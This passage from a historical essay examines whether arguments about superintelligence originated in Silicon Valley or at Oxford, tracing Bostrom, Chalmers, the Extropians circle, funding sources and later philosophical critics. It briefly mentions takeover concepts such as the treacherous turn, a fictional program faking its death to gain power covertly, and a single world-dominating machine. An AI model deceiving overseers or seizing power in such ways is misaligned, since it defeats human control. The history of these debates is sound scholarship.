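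In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace predictions of runaway progress back through Vinge and the mathematician John von Neumann to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 expected thought to accelerate towards infinity by 2025 at the latest. They say that in *Superintelligence* Bostrom rejects the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil but brings back their influence by relying on expert surveys. About 68% of respondents to his survey with Müller came from conferences the two men had helped to run, and many may already have held singularitarian views. Fisher and Severini conclude that the survey hides this influence and gives it "an air of scientific credibility".

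Critics are right to be suspicious of the sample in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but its effect on the forecast seems modest. Among the highly cited researchers, who were not recruited through a conference, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, ten years later than for the whole sample. The comparison is rough because so few of those researchers replied. The criticism also affects only the timing, since Bostrom's claims about a superintelligence's goals don't depend on any survey.

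Other recent writers disagree about whether the wider field of AI safety began in academia. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, say that it developed mainly outside universities. They classified 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that safety research rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. These figures show how recently the subject became common at these conferences, but not where it started. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says that the field began with "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". That description makes the field sound more academic than it was, because Yudkowsky has never held a university post in philosophy.

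Some critics care more about the argument's present effect than its origin. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, credits the basic chain of reasoning to Good and Bostrom but says it mainly serves to distract people from the power of technology companies. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch says longtermism and Effective Altruism get outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Both claims could be true even if the argument came entirely from Oxford.

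The phrase "Silicon Valley arguments" can mean that somebody wrote the arguments in Silicon Valley, that they came from a circle with many Californian members, or that people there made them famous and paid for the work.

### Whether anyone wrote them in Silicon Valley

Bostrom didn't make his arguments about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. The closest he came was a 2001 talk in Palo Alto, which he expanded into the 2002 paper, and that paper has only a few lines on superintelligence.

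Several parts of the argument are also older than Silicon Valley's interest in it. The writer C. Maxwell Cade argued in 1966 that a country led by a superior machine would come to dominate the world, and that other countries would have to do the same or submit. He expected the whole planet to end up under one central authority, much like Bostrom's singleton. In Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a program fakes its own death to gain power in secret, which is close to the treacherous turn. Moravec suggested in 1988 that people might need to develop AI quickly to protect themselves from other dangers, as Bostrom did in 2003. Bostrom may not have taken any of this from Cade or Ryan, but people outside the Valley had already thought of it.

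One important exception is the instrumental convergence thesis, one of Bostrom's two main claims about how a superintelligence would behave, which came largely from Silicon Valley. Steve Omohundro was working in Palo Alto when he wrote its acknowledged forerunner, *The Basic AI Drives*, though he was a computer scientist with his own small company and the paper did not come from one of the industry's largest firms. The Singularity Institute had also moved to the area by then, and Bostrom cites several of its writers in the part of his 2012 paper on this thesis.

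Bostrom posted the main idea of the orthogonality thesis to the Extropians mailing list from London in 1998, and defended it in 2012 by drawing on Hume and Parfit. At Oxford, he developed the detailed model of how fast machines would improve and most of the case that a single project could take over.

### A circle with many Californian members

This second meaning fits the record much better. In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a debate he ran partly on the Extropians list, and the guest list gives a good picture of the circle. Thirteen of them commented, and Vinge replied before the discussion opened to everyone on the Extropians list.

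Bostrom was one of the 34, as were all five people he thanked in his forecasting paper. Of the ten works he cited in the 2003 paper, eight were by Vinge or by people Hanson had invited, including Bostrom's own two. The others were the books by Kurzweil and Freitas.

At least ten of the guests lived in California, including Hanson himself, Drexler and Finney. But the guests were a varied group. The economists Brad DeLong and Hal Varian and the biologist Gunther Stent were professors at Berkeley. Hanson also invited the physicist Freeman Dyson from Princeton, Marvin Minsky from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and I. J. Good, who was then in Virginia. Hanson was at Berkeley when he drew up the list, so he may have known more Californians than a typical member of the Extropians list. Even so, Californian futurists were a large part of Bostrom's early audience, and he took many of his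 sources from the same group.

Oxford later influenced California too. Sandberg says that the Future of Humanity Institute helped to start the group blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and that LessWrong grew out of the blog. The Oxford institute therefore contributed to rationalism, which Gebru and Torres treat as one of the Californian movements behind the AI race. By the time Bostrom was writing the book, people in both places were commenting on each other's drafts, and it is often impossible to say which side an idea came from, as with the paperclip maker.

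### Who made the argument famous and who paid for it

Silicon Valley helped make the argument famous. Fisher and Severini list Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Peter Thiel alongside Musk and Gates among the people who endorsed Bostrom's book. The ideas also reached the industry through Yudkowsky. Religion News Service reports that Altman has credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and playing an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Some of the contact took place in England, where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute's first conference on AI in January 2011, well before Google bought the company.

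Most of the Silicon Valley money came after *Superintelligence* was published, too late to pay for any of the five publications. By Sandberg's figures, Bostrom's institute received roughly £4.2 million up to 2016 from its main donors, the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and private individuals. After the book came out, its researchers received $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that was distributing mostly Musk's money, and €2 million from the European Research Council. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation then made the two largest grants, totaling £14.9 million, about three and a half times what the main donors had given up to 2016. The philosophy faculty's hiring freeze left much of this money unspent. In explaining the first of these grants, Open Philanthropy also listed the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, as a funder of the institute.

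### David Chalmers and the Singularity Summit

Another academic philosopher, David Chalmers, also took up the subject. Chalmers, one of the best-known living philosophers of mind, was working at the Australian National University in Canberra when he published *The Singularity* in the refereed *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. He had become interested in these ideas as a student, but an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York led him to work on them. The Singularity Institute organised the summit, and Chalmers thanks the institute's president, Michael Vassar, and its researcher Carl Shulman for comments on the paper.

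Chalmers was defending the step from human-level machines to much more intelligent ones, which Bostrom had covered in only a few sentences in 1998 and 2003. As Fisher and Severini note, Chalmers describes two processes that could reinforce each other, Good's intelligence explosion and a "speed explosion" in which machines design faster machines.

In a simple example of the speed explosion, engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and AIs running on those computers then take over the engineering. They think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so speed would become infinite by then if nothing intervened. In practice, the bottlenecks that Thorstad describes would prevent this.

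Chalmers also asked whether intelligence would constrain a machine's values, two years before Bostrom's paper on the orthogonality thesis. He saw that the answer depends partly on an old dispute. A sufficiently rational machine might turn out to be moral if Kant was right that reason leads to morality, but it could have almost any values if Hume was right. Chalmers thus stated the connection to academic philosophy that Bostrom had left out in 2003.

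Many more academics responded to Chalmers than had responded to Bostrom. In 2012 the journal published a symposium on Chalmers's paper with 26 contributions, including one by Shulman and Bostrom. The symposium on Bostrom's *Futures* article in 2003 had five commentators. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, still cites Chalmers for the claim that superintelligent systems would quickly improve themselves and Bostrom for what would happen next.

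Chalmers's paper isn't a Silicon Valley argument just because he had spoken at a Singularity Institute event. He had an established reputation in another field and didn't depend on the institute for a job or an audience. By the same standard, Bostrom's friendships with Californian futurists don't settle whether his arguments belong to Silicon Valley. But Chalmers's paper also contains evidence for the label. He writes that academics had largely ignored the subject, and that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He lists Bostrom's 1998 and 2003 papers among the exceptions. Without that outside discussion, and the invitation that came from it, Chalmers might never have written about superintelligence.

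### Oxford's prestige and the philosophers' objections

A critic could accept all of this and still argue, with some evidence, that Oxford mainly contributed its name. Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile mentions Bostrom's Oxford appointment in its opening sentence. Ough reports in *Asterisk* that Bostrom's membership of the philosophy faculty also enabled him to win James Martin's support. People at Bostrom's institute used to say that the university had seated the two men together at a dinner for donors, but Ough writes that the details are hazy and that Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

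Yudkowsky had been publishing similar warnings since the early 2000s, but philosophers and reviewers gave far more attention to Bostrom. Bostrom wrote more carefully and made more distinctions, which probably explains part of the difference. But the *New York Review of Books* probably would not have asked John Searle to review the same book if its author had lacked a university post and a well-known publisher.

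It is partly true that referees and philosophers tested Bostrom's ideas and found that they held up, but most of the detailed philosophical criticism came after the book was famous, too late for Musk and Gates to have relied on it. Before 2014, his claims about superintelligence had faced the referees of 2002 and 2012, the five commentators in *Futures* and a few other critics. Müller and Cannon published their objection to the orthogonality thesis in 2021, Dung's defence of the thesis appeared in 2024, and much of the work on instrumental convergence by Thorstad, Tarsney and others is from the past few years.

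The orthogonality thesis and narrower versions of instrumental convergence have held up fairly well under criticism, but the case for an intelligence explosion still lacks the evidence that Thorstad asked for. If the arguments had only Oxford's prestige behind them, they would probably have collapsed by now. But anyone who accepted the whole case in 2014 because it came from Oxford was relying on scrutiny that had hardly begun.

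The prestige probably helped attract the criticism. Academic philosophers answer articles in *Minds and Machines* and books from major university presses, but they rarely spend years answering posts on a mailing list. Oxford University Press has since published some of the critics too. Fisher and Severini's article appeared in its *Oxford Intersections* series, and Torres wrote the TESCREAL entry in one of its encyclopedias.
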